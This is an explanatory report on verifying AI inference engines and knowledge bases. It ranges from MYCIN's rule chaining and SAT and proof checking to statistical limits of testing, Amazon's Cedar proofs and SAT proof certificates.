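# Verifying AI inference engines and knowledge bases

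## Inference engines, knowledge bases and what there is to verify

An inference engine is a general-purpose program that draws conclusions from a knowledge base, which is a store of facts, rules or models about some subject. Many AI systems combine the two, including hospital software that warns of dangerous prescriptions, spacecraft software that works out which valve has stuck, programs that check mathematical proofs and, loosely speaking, chatbots. The best-known early example is MYCIN, which a Stanford group began developing in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics for bacterial infections. Its builders turned what specialists told them into rules. Much of today's AI instead learns its knowledge from data or text.

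When such a system gives a wrong answer, the fault may lie in the engine, the knowledge, how the two are connected to the world, or an attacker's interference. Evidence that rules out one of these does little to rule out the others, so it helps to distinguish them precisely.

### A drug order, run in both directions

Take a knowledge base of two rules:

- Rule 1: if the order is for amoxicillin, then the order is for a penicillin.
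- Rule 2: if the order is for a penicillin and the patient is allergic to penicillin, then raise an alert.

A doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. The engine now has two rules and two facts.

In forward chaining, the engine starts from the facts and compares them with the conditions of each rule. On the first pass, Rule 2 does not apply because no fact identifies the order as a penicillin. Rule 1 does apply, so the engine adds the fact that the order is for a penicillin. On the next pass, both conditions of Rule 2 hold, and the engine raises the alert. A further pass adds nothing new, so the engine stops.

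Backward chaining starts from a goal, here to determine whether an alert is due. Only Rule 2 ends in an alert, so its two conditions become the new goals. Rule 1 establishes that the order is for a penicillin, because the order is for amoxicillin. No rule has a conclusion about allergies, so the engine looks in the patient's record or asks the doctor. Both conditions hold, so the engine concludes that an alert is due.

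*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book on the project, explains both methods using a chain of the same shape. The conclusion has the same justification either way, but the program behaves quite differently. MYCIN mostly ran backward, collecting only the evidence needed for its current goal, which is why its consultations took the form of questions to the physician.

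MYCIN's inference engine is separate from its medical rules, so the same program should be able to diagnose car horns if those rules are replaced with rules about horns. Bill van Melle, at Stanford, set out to test this in 1974. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, a later chapter of the same book, recounts how he turned the horn-circuit pages of a 1975 Pontiac service manual into fifteen rules, substituted them for the medical ones, and found that the engine worked. The work grew into EMYCIN, a kit for building advisory programs, which *The Emycin Manual*, by van Melle, Scott and colleagues, describes as resting on MYCIN's domain-independent core. The work also revealed places where the engine was not fully separate from medicine. The supposedly general code sometimes used the word "organism" to mean "cause", which is harmless for infections but doesn't fit a car horn.

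### Solvers, proof checkers, policies and devices

The same division turns up in programs that look nothing like MYCIN. A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Let *a* stand for "the order is for amoxicillin", *p* for "the order is for a penicillin", *g* for "the patient is allergic" and *r* for "an alert is due". Writing ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the drug example becomes

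(¬a ∨ p) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬g ∨ r) ∧ a ∧ g ∧ ¬r

The first two brackets are the rules, *a* and *g* are the facts, and the last term means that no alert is due. Since *a* is true, the first bracket requires *p* to be true. Together, *p* and *g* require *r* to be true, which contradicts the last term. The solver therefore reports that no assignment satisfies the formula, so the alert must follow from the rules and facts. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain numbers (such as a maximum dose), strings and other data types. In both cases, all the medical content is in the formula.

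In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, people or AI systems write proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks them. The kernel contains the rules of logic, while users supply earlier theorems and the definitions of concepts such as prime numbers and continuous functions. Unlike a rule engine, the kernel does not have to find the conclusion, only check the proof of it. If a user defines "prime" incorrectly, a correct kernel will still accept a valid proof about "primes", even though the proof is about the numbers that fit the incorrect definition.

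Policy engines such as Amazon's Cedar apply an administrator's policies to decide whether a person or program may perform an action, such as opening a file. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) treats a security policy as a partial specification of the system. On this view, when something goes wrong, either the system failed to enforce the policy or the policy failed to describe what its owners wanted.

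A diagnosis engine works from a model of a device. NASA's Livingstone, for instance, uses a description of each component's normal and faulty modes, along with the commands sent and the sensor readings returned. If the software commands a valve to open and the flow sensor reads zero, the engine searches for combinations of modes that fit, such as a valve stuck shut or a failed sensor. Pecheur and Nelson (2002), in *New V&V Tools for Diagnostic Modeling Environment (DME)*, add the physical device as a third part alongside the engine and the model, because the model can be wrong about the device. If a real pipe retains no water, a model in which inflow and outflow differ is inaccurate, however well the engine reasons from it.

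### Where language models break the pattern

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece, or token, at a time. Its weights, often billions of numbers, hold what it learned in training. A serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang runs those weights to answer users' requests. Engineers call this "inference". *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (Pan and Li, 2025) describes how these engines execute the model's mathematical operations, group requests into batches, schedule them and manage memory. On the surface, the arrangement closely resembles MYCIN, because one serving engine can run many different models without being rewritten when the weights are swapped.

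The likeness fails on the point that matters most for verification, which is where the inference happens. When a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the serving engine does arithmetic, and none of its code links Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Anthropic's researchers found that link inside the network. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, they could see and manipulate an intermediate step that represented Texas. The finding carries weight because they could manipulate the step as well as see it. In another experiment from the same work, which *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* summarizes, the researchers replaced internal values that stood for "antonym" with values for "synonym", and the model completed "the opposite of small is" with "little". These are selected prompts on one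 model, but they show that a two-step inference can happen in the weights.

A language model does not always connect the facts it has, as a rule engine would. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports tests of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, since superseded, on questions that require connecting two or three facts without writing out any reasoning. The model has no setting that turns reasoning off, so the test relied on a workaround. The model correctly answered 46% of the two-step questions and 18% of the three-step ones. Those scores rose to 60% and 34% when the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, which added no relevant facts. One cannot tell from a wrong answer alone whether the model lacked a fact or failed to connect two that it had. In MYCIN, one could find out by reading the rules.

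Knowledge and reasoning can be traced to separate parts of a network only roughly. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) review earlier evidence that the lower and middle layers often support factual associations, while upper layers matter for some arithmetic and multi-step work. They caution that the separation is not strict and claim no causal result from their own comparison of internal patterns across tasks. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) makes a clean split look even less likely. In its experiments, letting a model reason first brought out correct facts that it would otherwise almost never produce, even over many attempts. Part of the gain came simply from generating more tokens, which gives the network room to compute, and part came from recalling related facts on the way. If the model invented one of those intermediate facts, the final answer was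 more often wrong. *Digital Metabolism* (2026) goes further and describes language models as both compute engine and knowledge base, with facts and reasoning overlapping in the same weights.

A proof that vLLM computes exactly what the weights specify would be useful, since serving engines have bugs, but it would not show that the model reasons validly. In a language model, most of the work that MYCIN's inference engine does is instead determined by the weights, which correspond to MYCIN's knowledge base.

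### What the division buys and what it hides

Separating the engine from the knowledge base saves a great deal of work where the separation is real. Pecheur and Nelson divide the checking of an engine into two hard tasks, proving that its algorithms compute the specified results and proving that the code implements those algorithms. These tasks need doing only once, typically by the engine's developers. After that, users can rely on the engine much as programmers rely on a compiler, and each new domain needs checking only for its knowledge and its connections. Morell (1989), in *Use of Metaknowledge in the Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a report for NASA, goes further and claims that an off-the-shelf engine requires no verification at all. This is true only if someone verified the engine before it was released. Morell also warns that a fault in a custom-built engine can affect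 all processing even when the knowledge is perfect. That warning applies even more to an off-the-shelf engine, because many systems share it.

The division is also misleading because a correct engine applies false rules exactly as it applies true ones. The MYCIN book mentions Babylonian tablets, catalogued by about 650 BC, that hold omens in the same if-then form as MYCIN's rules. One omen predicts that if a horse enters a man's house and bites an ass or a man, the owner will die. A flawless engine given that rule and a report of such a bite would correctly derive the owner's death. The same problem arises if someone entering Rule 1 types "macrolide", another family of antibiotics, in place of "penicillin". The engine still works correctly and every proof about it still holds, but the allergic patient gets amoxicillin with no alert.

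A false statement also does not always look false. Morell gives the example of a knowledge base of football players that records "Joe" as both male and pregnant. The first entry is wrong if Joe is Josephine Doolittle, and the second is wrong if Joe is the quarterback Joe Montana. Software can flag the pair as suspicious, as tools for finding conflicts between rules do, but only someone who knows who Joe is can tell which entry to correct.

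Missing knowledge can be even harder to notice. One EMYCIN example is a toy adviser on business computing whose only rule covered payroll. When asked about an inventory problem, it printed that it could reach no conclusion. A drug-alert system that lacks the relevant rule prints nothing, and a doctor will take the absence of an alert to mean that the drug is safe.

### The terms

Verification is checking that a system meets its stated specification; validation is checking that it does what its users need, whatever the specification says. Preece, in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's version: verification asks about "building the system right", validation about "building the right system". Suppose the specification calls for an alert whenever a doctor orders a penicillin for a patient with a coded penicillin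 allergy. A system can pass verification against that sentence and fail validation, because nurses at this hospital type allergies into a free-text box. (Avižienis and colleagues use "validation" more narrowly, for checking the specification itself.)

Dependability is correct and continued service despite accidental faults, and security is the same despite deliberate attempts to cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues define dependability more broadly, as the ability to deliver "service that can justifiably be trusted", and count malicious faults among the threats to it. The narrower sense is more useful because evidence about how a system handles accidents is often little help in judging how it handles attacks.

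In logicians' terms, an engine is sound if every conclusion it draws follows from its knowledge base and input, and complete if it can draw every conclusion that does follow. An engine that goes through the rules once, in order, and then stops will never raise the alert if Rule 2 comes before Rule 1 in the file. It is sound on this input, because it has concluded nothing false, but it is incomplete. An engine that skipped the allergy condition in Rule 2 would be unsound, because it would raise alerts for everybody on penicillin. People also call a rule base complete if it covers every valid input. The two-rule base is incomplete in that sense, and a better engine would not fix it, because ampicillin is also a penicillin and no rule identifies it as one.

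The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a verification result to hold. For a computer-checked proof that the alert engine is sound, it includes the proof checker, the formal statement of what "follows" means, and usually the compiler and the processor. "Trusted" here means only that the result depends on these parts. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", and a long list of such dependences weakens a proof.

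### Written and learned knowledge

MYCIN's specialists could read and dispute its rules, and *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* credits that openness with helping them find the sources of poor performance. The knowledge a neural network learns cannot be read this way. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic states that the strategies its models learn are "inscrutable" to their developers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that high confidence in a critical component requires a thorough understanding of how it works, which is currently infeasible for machine-learned components. They conclude that designers should surround such components with simpler guards rather than rely on them. Still, reviewers who can read a rule base may not find its errors. Preece points out that experts often cannot say what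 they know, and that comparing formal rules with what is in an expert's head is partly subjective.

### Four questions

Pecheur and Nelson show how separate checks can together support a claim about a whole system. The system can make the required diagnosis if an ideal engine with an ideal model could make it, the real engine matches its specification, the model matches the device as specified, and the real device matches that specification too. If any condition fails, the conclusion no longer follows. Their criteria concern accidental errors, and they treat the fit with the operating environment as a further step. Adding that step and the possibility of an attacker, and extending the criteria from devices to any subject matter, gives four questions to ask about any engine and its knowledge.

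1. Is the engine faithful to the meaning of its language? A rule engine should draw the conclusions that its rules and facts support and no others. A serving engine should compute what the weights prescribe.
2. Is the knowledge true and sufficient? This covers the mistyped drug family and the missing ampicillin rule. For a language model it also has to cover much of the reasoning.
3. Does the assembled system work with its inputs and interfaces? Good rules and a good engine still fail if the ordering screen sends a brand name that no rule mentions. Pecheur and Nelson give a case from hardware: after a command, the software has to wait before it reads the sensor, because the physical effect takes time to arrive.
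4. Can anyone tamper with any part? An intruder, or an insider with a grudge, might alter the rules, the engine, the patient's record, the text from which a model learns or the documents it looks up. Tests with honest inputs can all pass while that door stands open.

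## What logic and statistics allow anyone to show

Logic and statistics limit what the result of any checking tool or test can mean. Logic can show what follows from a body of knowledge and whether that knowledge contradicts itself, and statistics can show how often a system is likely to fail on inputs like those it has already processed.

### Rules as axioms

Morell treats a knowledge-based system as a deductive system. The knowledge base supplies the axioms, the statements taken as given. The inference engine supplies the rules of inference, the permitted steps from some statements to others. An interpretation connects the symbols to things in the world, so that *p* means that this order is for a penicillin.

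If every axiom is true under the interpretation and every step preserves truth, then every conclusion is true, however long the chain, so it makes sense to check the engine and the knowledge separately. Morell calls a system consistent only if nothing in its starting knowledge, and nothing the engine adds, is false of the world. The standard definition in logic, which Zhang and Luqi (1999) use in *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies*, is much weaker. It counts a set of statements as consistent if it has a model, meaning a possible state of affairs, not necessarily the actual one, in which all the statements are true together. This report uses "consistent" in the weaker sense from here on because software can check it.

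Morell distinguishes three kinds of incompleteness: a missing rule, an engine that stops too early, and a language that cannot express the problem. Zhang and Luqi make completeness easier to check by defining it relative to a list of questions. A rule base is complete for the list if the engine can derive a definite yes or no to each question. Someone has to write the list, and the check will not detect questions they left out.

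### What a contradiction does

Suppose the hospital adds a third rule to its drug-alert system. Some allergic patients undergo desensitisation, a procedure that gives them temporary tolerance of a drug, and Rule 3 states that no alert is due for them. A doctor now orders amoxicillin for a desensitised patient whose record still lists the allergy. Rules 1 and 2 imply that an alert is due, and Rule 3 implies that it is not. From there, an engine that uses the whole of classical logic can derive anything, for instance that the maximum dose is one kilogram:

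1. An alert is due. (Rules 1 and 2.)
2. An alert is due, or the maximum dose is one kilogram. (If a statement is true, then "that statement or any other" is true too.)
3. An alert is not due. (Rule 3.)
4. The maximum dose is one kilogram. (Line 3 eliminates the first half of line 2, so the second half must hold.)

Every step is valid, and any other statement could replace the one about the dose. A SAT solver accepts a conclusion if no assignment satisfies the rules and facts together with the conclusion's negation. When the rules and facts contradict each other, no assignment satisfies them to begin with, so the solver also accepts every conclusion. A contradictory rule base also counts as complete, since a classical engine can derive both yes and no for every question on the list. Proof assistants have the same risk, and researchers have found bugs that let a kernel accept a proof of a false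 statement.

A production-rule engine, which fires if-then rules and updates a store of facts, avoids this error because it applies only the rules in its file, and none of them builds the "or" of line 2. But it can give different results for the same patient and the same rules. In Zhang and Luqi's account of such engines, a negative conclusion removes a fact from the store. If Rule 2 fires and then Rule 3, the engine adds the alert and then deletes it, so the doctor sees no alert. If Rule 3 fires first, there is no alert to delete, so Rule 2 then adds one and the doctor sees it. The result depends on how the engine chooses between rules that are ready to fire, and either result looks normal on the screen.

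The contradiction also stays hidden until a patient has the combination of facts that triggers it. Zhang and Luqi call a rule base temporarily consistent when it has a model for the facts currently in the store but would have none if some other legitimate fact were added. A hospital needs consistency for every legitimate combination of facts, and just twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient allow about a million combinations.

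### The price of checking

How much work a consistency check takes depends on what the rules can express. The useful case that takes the least work is a set of propositional Horn rules. "Propositional" means the rules deal in fixed statements, each true or false. A Horn rule has conditions joined by "and", none of them negated, and it either draws a single conclusion or forbids the conditions from all holding together. All three drug rules fit this definition, including Rule 3, which is equivalent to forbidding "desensitised" and "alert due" from holding together.

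To check such a set against one patient's facts, a program counts the unmet conditions of each rule. For each fact, it subtracts one from the count of every rule that has this fact as a condition. When a rule's count reaches zero, the program adds the rule's conclusion to the facts. If a prohibition's count reaches zero, the rules and facts contradict each other. The program handles each condition at most once, so the time grows linearly with the total length of the rules.

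The method breaks down if the hospital adds the rule that a rash after amoxicillin means an allergy or a viral infection. The program then has to consider both possibilities instead of adding a single conclusion, and thirty such rules can combine in more than a billion ways. Checking whether general propositional rules are consistent is the SAT problem, which Stephen Cook proved NP-complete in 1971. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed assignment of true and false satisfies the rules, but finding one that does is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. This result applies to the worst case, and solvers often settle very large formulas that arise in practice.

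First-order logic adds variables and words such as "every" and "some", so that one rule can cover all patients and all drugs. Consistency is undecidable in full first-order logic. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved results in 1936 which imply that no program can take any set of first-order statements and always report correctly whether it is consistent. If the statements are contradictory, a systematic search through all possible proofs will eventually reach a contradiction, but if they are consistent, the search may run for ever. (Zhang and Luqi call consistency "semi-decidable", but strictly that term applies to inconsistency.) A program could instead look for a model, meaning a world in which all the statements are true, but that search may also run for ever. For example, suppose the statements are that every dose has a later dose, that no dose is later than itself, and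 that if one dose is later than a second and the second is later than a third, the first is later than the third. These are consistent, but only in a world with infinitely many doses, so a program that tries ever larger finite worlds will never find a model.

The usual remedy is to use a weaker language. If rules can refer only to a fixed list of named patients and drugs, a program can replace each rule about "every patient and every drug" with one propositional rule for each pair. With a thousand patients and five hundred drugs, one rule becomes half a million, which is still a finite number. Description logics, which underlie medical vocabularies such as SNOMED CT, instead limit how statements can combine, so that a check always finishes. Zhang and Luqi cite an algorithm that finds every inconsistency in one restricted class of rule bases, but nobody can tell in advance from the form of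 the rules alone whether a given rule base will stay within that class.

What the designer gives up is expressiveness. A language with no arithmetic cannot state that a patient's paracetamol, summed over any number of orders, must stay below a limit. The designer has then bought a guaranteed answer about consistency at the cost of Morell's third kind of incompleteness. (The weights of a neural network are not statements in any of these languages, and proving things about them is hard for reasons of its own.)

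### Why logic cannot reach the world

Logical checks depend only on the pattern of the symbols in a rule base, so swapping the words "penicillin" and "macrolide" throughout would not change any result. For the same reason, a consistency check passes the mistyped rule that makes amoxicillin a macrolide, which is false but contradicts nothing else in the rule base.

A further axiom stating that amoxicillin is not a macrolide would expose the error. Morell similarly recommends writing a second set of assertions about the domain and checking the knowledge base against it, but points out that if this second description were complete, it could simply replace the knowledge base. A partial description catches only the errors it covers, and if both descriptions repeat an error from the same outdated textbook, the check will miss it. Proofs about software have the same limitation. Littlewood and Strigini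 (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment rather than to the product itself. Someone must eventually compare the system's answers with real patients or valves, and can do so for only some of them.

### Counting tests without a failure

Let *p* be the probability that the system fails on a random case from real use. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run is good evidence against a given failure rate if a system that bad would seldom produce one. Taking "seldom" to mean 5% of the time gives

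(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For *p* = 0.001, the top is −2.9957 and the bottom is −0.0010005, so the tester needs 2,995 tests without a failure. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the formula gives about 3/*p*. For a failure rate of one in a billion, that is about 3 billion tests. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figures for safety software, with 4.6 in place of 3 for 99% confidence. The formula also applies to a random sample of facts from a knowledge base.

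Testing can show that a program meets the smaller of these targets. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the assessment of a program designed to shut down a nuclear reactor. The target was at most one failure per thousand demands, which was modest because the plant had a separate, simpler backup system. The utility had a simulator that could generate realistic emergencies, and volunteered to show that the program met the target. Handling 4,603 of these emergencies without a failure would be enough for 99% confidence.

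If the program fails partway through the test, fixing the fault and restarting the same test is too lenient. A program that fails once per thousand demands has a 1% chance of passing each time, so with enough attempts it will pass without getting any better. Littlewood and Wright propose a rule that takes the earlier failure into account. If the program fails on demand 1,000, it must complete 5,635 further demands without failure after the repair, which is more than the original test required.

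Testing is an impractical way to measure failure probabilities as low as one in a billion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a ten-hour flight. To estimate the failure rate directly, testers would need to see at least one failure. The expected wait is over a million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from a Bayesian calculation, which updates an observer's prior beliefs with evidence. An observer who starts out knowing nothing, and then sees a system run for *t* hours without failure, should give it an even chance of running another *t* hours without failure, so reaching even odds for a billion hours would require observing a billion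 hours without failure.

A record of ten successful products out of ten would come nowhere near filling the gap, since Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next product developed by the same method only an 11 in 12 chance of success. Voting between separately written programs is less reliable than it would be if their failures were independent. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, independently, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. Inputs that are hard for one team of programmers tend to be hard for the others.

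Computers have since become much faster. Three billion tests take 95 years at one per second but about five weeks at a thousand per second. In their twenty-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has extended what testers can show, and say they never set a fixed numerical limit. Doubts about whether the test equipment is correct now matter more than the number of tests.

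### What the formula assumes

The tests have to be independent. If 3,000 tests consist of thirty patient cases run a hundred times each, and the system always gives the same answer to the same input, the tester effectively has only thirty tests. Passing them all is then evidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

The tests also have to come from the same distribution as real use, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two must be identical. In one of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. No number of tests with good reception would have revealed this. When conditions change, old evidence loses much of its value. In a worked example about self-driving vehicles, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that 1,000 failure-free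 scenarios in one setting substitute for only about 120 in another, and even that figure depends on assumed prior beliefs about how the two settings compare.

Finally, the tester needs a reliable oracle, a way to tell whether each answer is right. If the oracle misses half of all failures, a clean run of 2,995 tests supports a failure rate of one in 500 instead of one in 1,000. If it always misses one kind of failure, testing can never reveal that kind. For AI systems the oracle is often a person, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that obtaining enough labelled cases is time-consuming. Labelling three billion drug orders by hand is impractical. The tester must also choose carefully which failures to count, since a system that raises an alert on every order will pass any test for missed alerts.

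### When someone else chooses the inputs

The failure rate *p* depends on both the system and how it is used, and an attacker can change how it is used. For example, a policy engine might have a trillion equally likely inputs, exactly one of which makes it grant access wrongly. Its failure rate is then one in a trillion, and three billion random tests have about a 0.3% chance of finding the bad input. But an attacker who knows that input can send it every time, which raises the failure rate to 100%.

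Ladkin and Littlewood describe a realistic version. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on its maintenance mode. That combination may never occur in years of operating records, so the statistics look excellent, but a malicious insider who knows it could disable the software almost continuously. Faults that are triggered this rarely are common. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Someone concerned only with accidents can nearly ignore such faults.

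In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) tried to adapt reliability statistics to deliberate attacks. They tentatively suggest measuring the effort an attacker spends before a breach rather than the time a system runs before a failure, since a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Effort includes money, skill and time, and an attacker may spend most of it practising on another copy of the system, where the owner cannot observe it.

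A proof that covers every input in its formal description avoids the problem of sampling, because it holds no matter who picks the input. It does not cover anything outside that description. For example, a theorem about a policy engine does not cover bribing a member of staff, which Littlewood and colleagues count as an attack.

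## Mathematical proofs about engines and their answers

Developers can prove an inference engine correct once, or they can have it issue a certificate with each answer. A certificate is a record that lets a separate, simpler program check the answer, so nobody has to trust the engine. Amazon's policy engine, Cedar, takes the first approach, and modern SAT solvers take the second.

### Cedar's model and its theorems

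TinyTodo is a demonstration program that uses Cedar to control access to task lists. One of its policies permits users to do anything with lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy applies to it and no forbid policy does.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon's developers wrote the engine twice. The production version is in Rust, a mainstream programming language. The other version is a short model in Lean that defines correct behaviour. The developers can prove theorems about this model and also run it to make decisions on real requests.

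An earlier model of about 6,000 lines was written in Dafny, a language whose verifier uses an SMT solver to find many proofs automatically. This suited simple security properties, but the hardest theorem needed about 2,000 lines of proof. Cedar (2023), the team's proposal to switch to Lean, argued that such proofs have to be spelled out in detail to survive later changes. The team accepted the proposal that October and deprecated the Dafny version the following March.

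The simplest theorem is that forbid overrides permit. The model lists the forbid policies that apply to a request, then the permit policies that apply, and answers "allow" only if the first list is empty and the second is not. If any forbid policy applies, the first list is not empty, so the answer is "deny", however many permit policies there are. Lean checks this argument for all possible requests and policies. Other theorems show that Cedar denies any request that no permit policy covers, that every function finishes, that considering only the policies relevant to a request gives the same decision as considering all of them, and that the order of the policies doesn't matter. Order does matter in the production-rule engine that could lose the desensitised patient's alert.

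The hardest theorem concerns the validator, which checks policies against a schema before anyone uses them. The schema lists the kinds of users and resources and their attributes. This check matters because Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error. If it ignores a permit policy, the worst result is a refusal, but a forbid policy with a misspelled attribute would silently stop forbidding. The theorem guarantees that if the data fit the schema, evaluating a policy the validator accepted never causes a type error, such as looking up an attribute that does not exist. Other errors, such as a sum too large for the engine's integers, can still happen.

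Disselkoen and colleagues give these sizes, in lines of code:

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust production code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | none | none | 4,114 |
| Custom sets and maps | 244 | 681 | none |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

The model is about a ninth the size of the production code, or a seventh without the parser, which has no model. Proving the theorems exposed four bugs, all in the validator. One bug made the validator run forever on some inputs, and the developers noticed it because Lean requires a proof that each function finishes.

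### Testing the code against the model

None of these theorems is about the Rust code that makes the actual decisions. The developers considered proving the Rust code correct, but found that the available tools could not handle much of Rust's standard library. They also considered running the Lean version in production, which would have meant debugging C code generated by Lean's compiler.

Cedar's developers chose differential testing, which means giving two implementations the same input and looking for different outputs. A program generates a schema, then users and resources that fit it, then policies and requests that mention them. It sends each case to both implementations and reports any difference. The Lean model takes a median of 6 microseconds to decide a case, so the daily six-hour run covers millions of cases for most components. According to Lean's developers, Amazon releases a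 new version of Cedar only if the model, proofs and differential tests are up to date.

Testing found 21 bugs. Ten were disagreements between the two versions. The other eleven came from property-based testing, which checks the Rust code against a stated rule. The developers test the parser this way, checking that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy.

When the Rust code and the model disagree, either one may be wrong. In one case, the Rust code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses and the model did not. In another, the specification was at fault because the model rejected "::", which is a valid address. The two versions also measured string length differently, because length can mean the number of bytes, character codes or visible characters. The developers eventually dropped that feature because they found it more confusing than useful.

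Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that testing missed. In one, the Rust code wrongly implemented the "in" operator, which determines whether a user belongs to a group. The test generator had never produced an input that triggered this bug or the endless loop in the validator that the proof exposed. Many test cases were also less useful than they looked, because in a typical run 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were simply "true" or "false". By the formula for clean test runs, three million agreements are good evidence that the versions disagree on fewer than one in a million cases of the kind the generator produces, but much weaker evidence about a request that an attacker has designed.

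### Proofs about policies

Cedar's security documentation says users are responsible for their own policies, and warns against building a policy by pasting text that someone else supplies. An attacker could supply text that closes the policy early and turns its remaining conditions into a comment, leaving a policy that permits everyone to do everything. Cedar would then allow every request that no forbid policy covers, as its theorems require.

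Cedar Analysis is a set of tools for finding mistakes in policies. It translates a question about policies into an SMT query, a formula describing the requests that would give an unwelcome answer. Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample, and if the solver reports that none exists, the policies are safe in that respect.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing application. Let *o* mean that the user owns the photo, *i* that the file is a PNG or JPEG image, and *p* that the photo is private. The original policy allows viewing when

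o ∨ (i ∧ ¬p)

A developer splits it into three simpler policies, permitting owners, permitting images and forbidding private files. Since forbid overrides permit, the new set allows viewing when

(o ∨ i) ∧ ¬p

To compare them, the tool first looks for a request that the old policy allows and the new set does not. It finds one when *o* and *p* are both true, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. It then looks for a request that only the new set allows. The photo would have to be public, and the user could not be its owner, because the old policy allows owners everything. The file would therefore have to be an image, but the old policy allows everyone to access public images. No such request exists, so the tool reports that the new set is "less permissive". Applying the privacy condition only to the image policy fixes the mistake, and when run again, the tool reports that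 the two sets are equivalent. Real queries are harder because they also involve file names, attributes and groups within groups.

A mistake in the translation could make the tool miss a dangerous request. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves in Lean that the translation is faithful. If the analysis reports that a set of policies denies everything, no well-formed request gets through. If it reports a counterexample, it is a real request that the policies allow.

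The central theorem is that two ways of evaluating a policy on a request give the same result. Cedar can evaluate the policy directly, or the tool can translate it into a formula and then fill in the request's values. Torlak's proof has two steps. The first shows that filling in the values before translating gives the same result as filling them in afterwards, and the second shows that the translation matches Cedar's own evaluation once all the values are filled in. Each step has its own proof, which works through the parts of the language one by one. Given both steps, the central theorem takes four lines. An earlier attempt in Dafny to prove it all at once took about 8,000 lines, covered only part of the language, and was hard to maintain.

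Counterexamples needed separate work because the solver can return a solution that Cedar does not allow. In Torlak's example, the solution makes a course category its own ancestor. The tool keeps the solver's values for entities that the policies can reach and removes the ancestors of all other entities. Torlak proved that this repair never changes what the policies decide.

Writing the models took 158 hours and 2,239 lines of code, and the proofs took 505 hours and 21,747 lines. After that, new analyses took little time. In one working day, Torlak wrote five that an Amazon service uses and proved them correct. A demonstration tool built on these analyses found likely mistakes in three of the eight example applications that Cedar's developers publish. As with Cedar itself, the production service runs a Rust version that developers test daily against the Lean version.

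### Checking a certificate by hand

Torlak's theorems assume that the SMT solver is correct. When a solver reports that a formula is satisfiable, it can supply values that anyone can substitute into the formula. When it reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, there is nothing to inspect, and for policies this is often the reassuring answer. A certificate supplies the missing evidence. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example small enough to check by hand, with four clauses:

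1. a ∨ b
2. a ∨ ¬b
3. ¬a ∨ b
4. ¬a ∨ ¬b

The certificate adds clauses, each of which must follow from the clauses before it, until it reaches the empty clause, which cannot be true because it has no parts. The check uses unit propagation, the rule that if every part of a clause but one is false, the remaining part must be true.

Clause 5 is just *a*. To check it, suppose that *a* is false. Clause 1 then requires *b* to be true, but that makes both halves of clause 2 false, so *a* must be true.

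Clause 6 is the empty clause. Clause 5 makes *a* true, clause 3 then makes *b* true, and together these values make both halves of clause 4 false. This time the check starts with no assumptions, so the contradiction follows from the formula alone, and the formula is unsatisfiable.

If clause 4 were missing, making *a* and *b* both true would satisfy the formula. When checking clause 6, the checker would then run out of clauses without reaching a contradiction, so it would reject the certificate. A bad step fails the check regardless of how the solver found it or whether the solver has bugs.

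In DRAT, a standard certificate format, the solver lists only the new clauses and any old ones it has finished with, so the checker has to search for the clauses that justify each step. LRAT adds that information. With *a* as variable 1, the certificate above is

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

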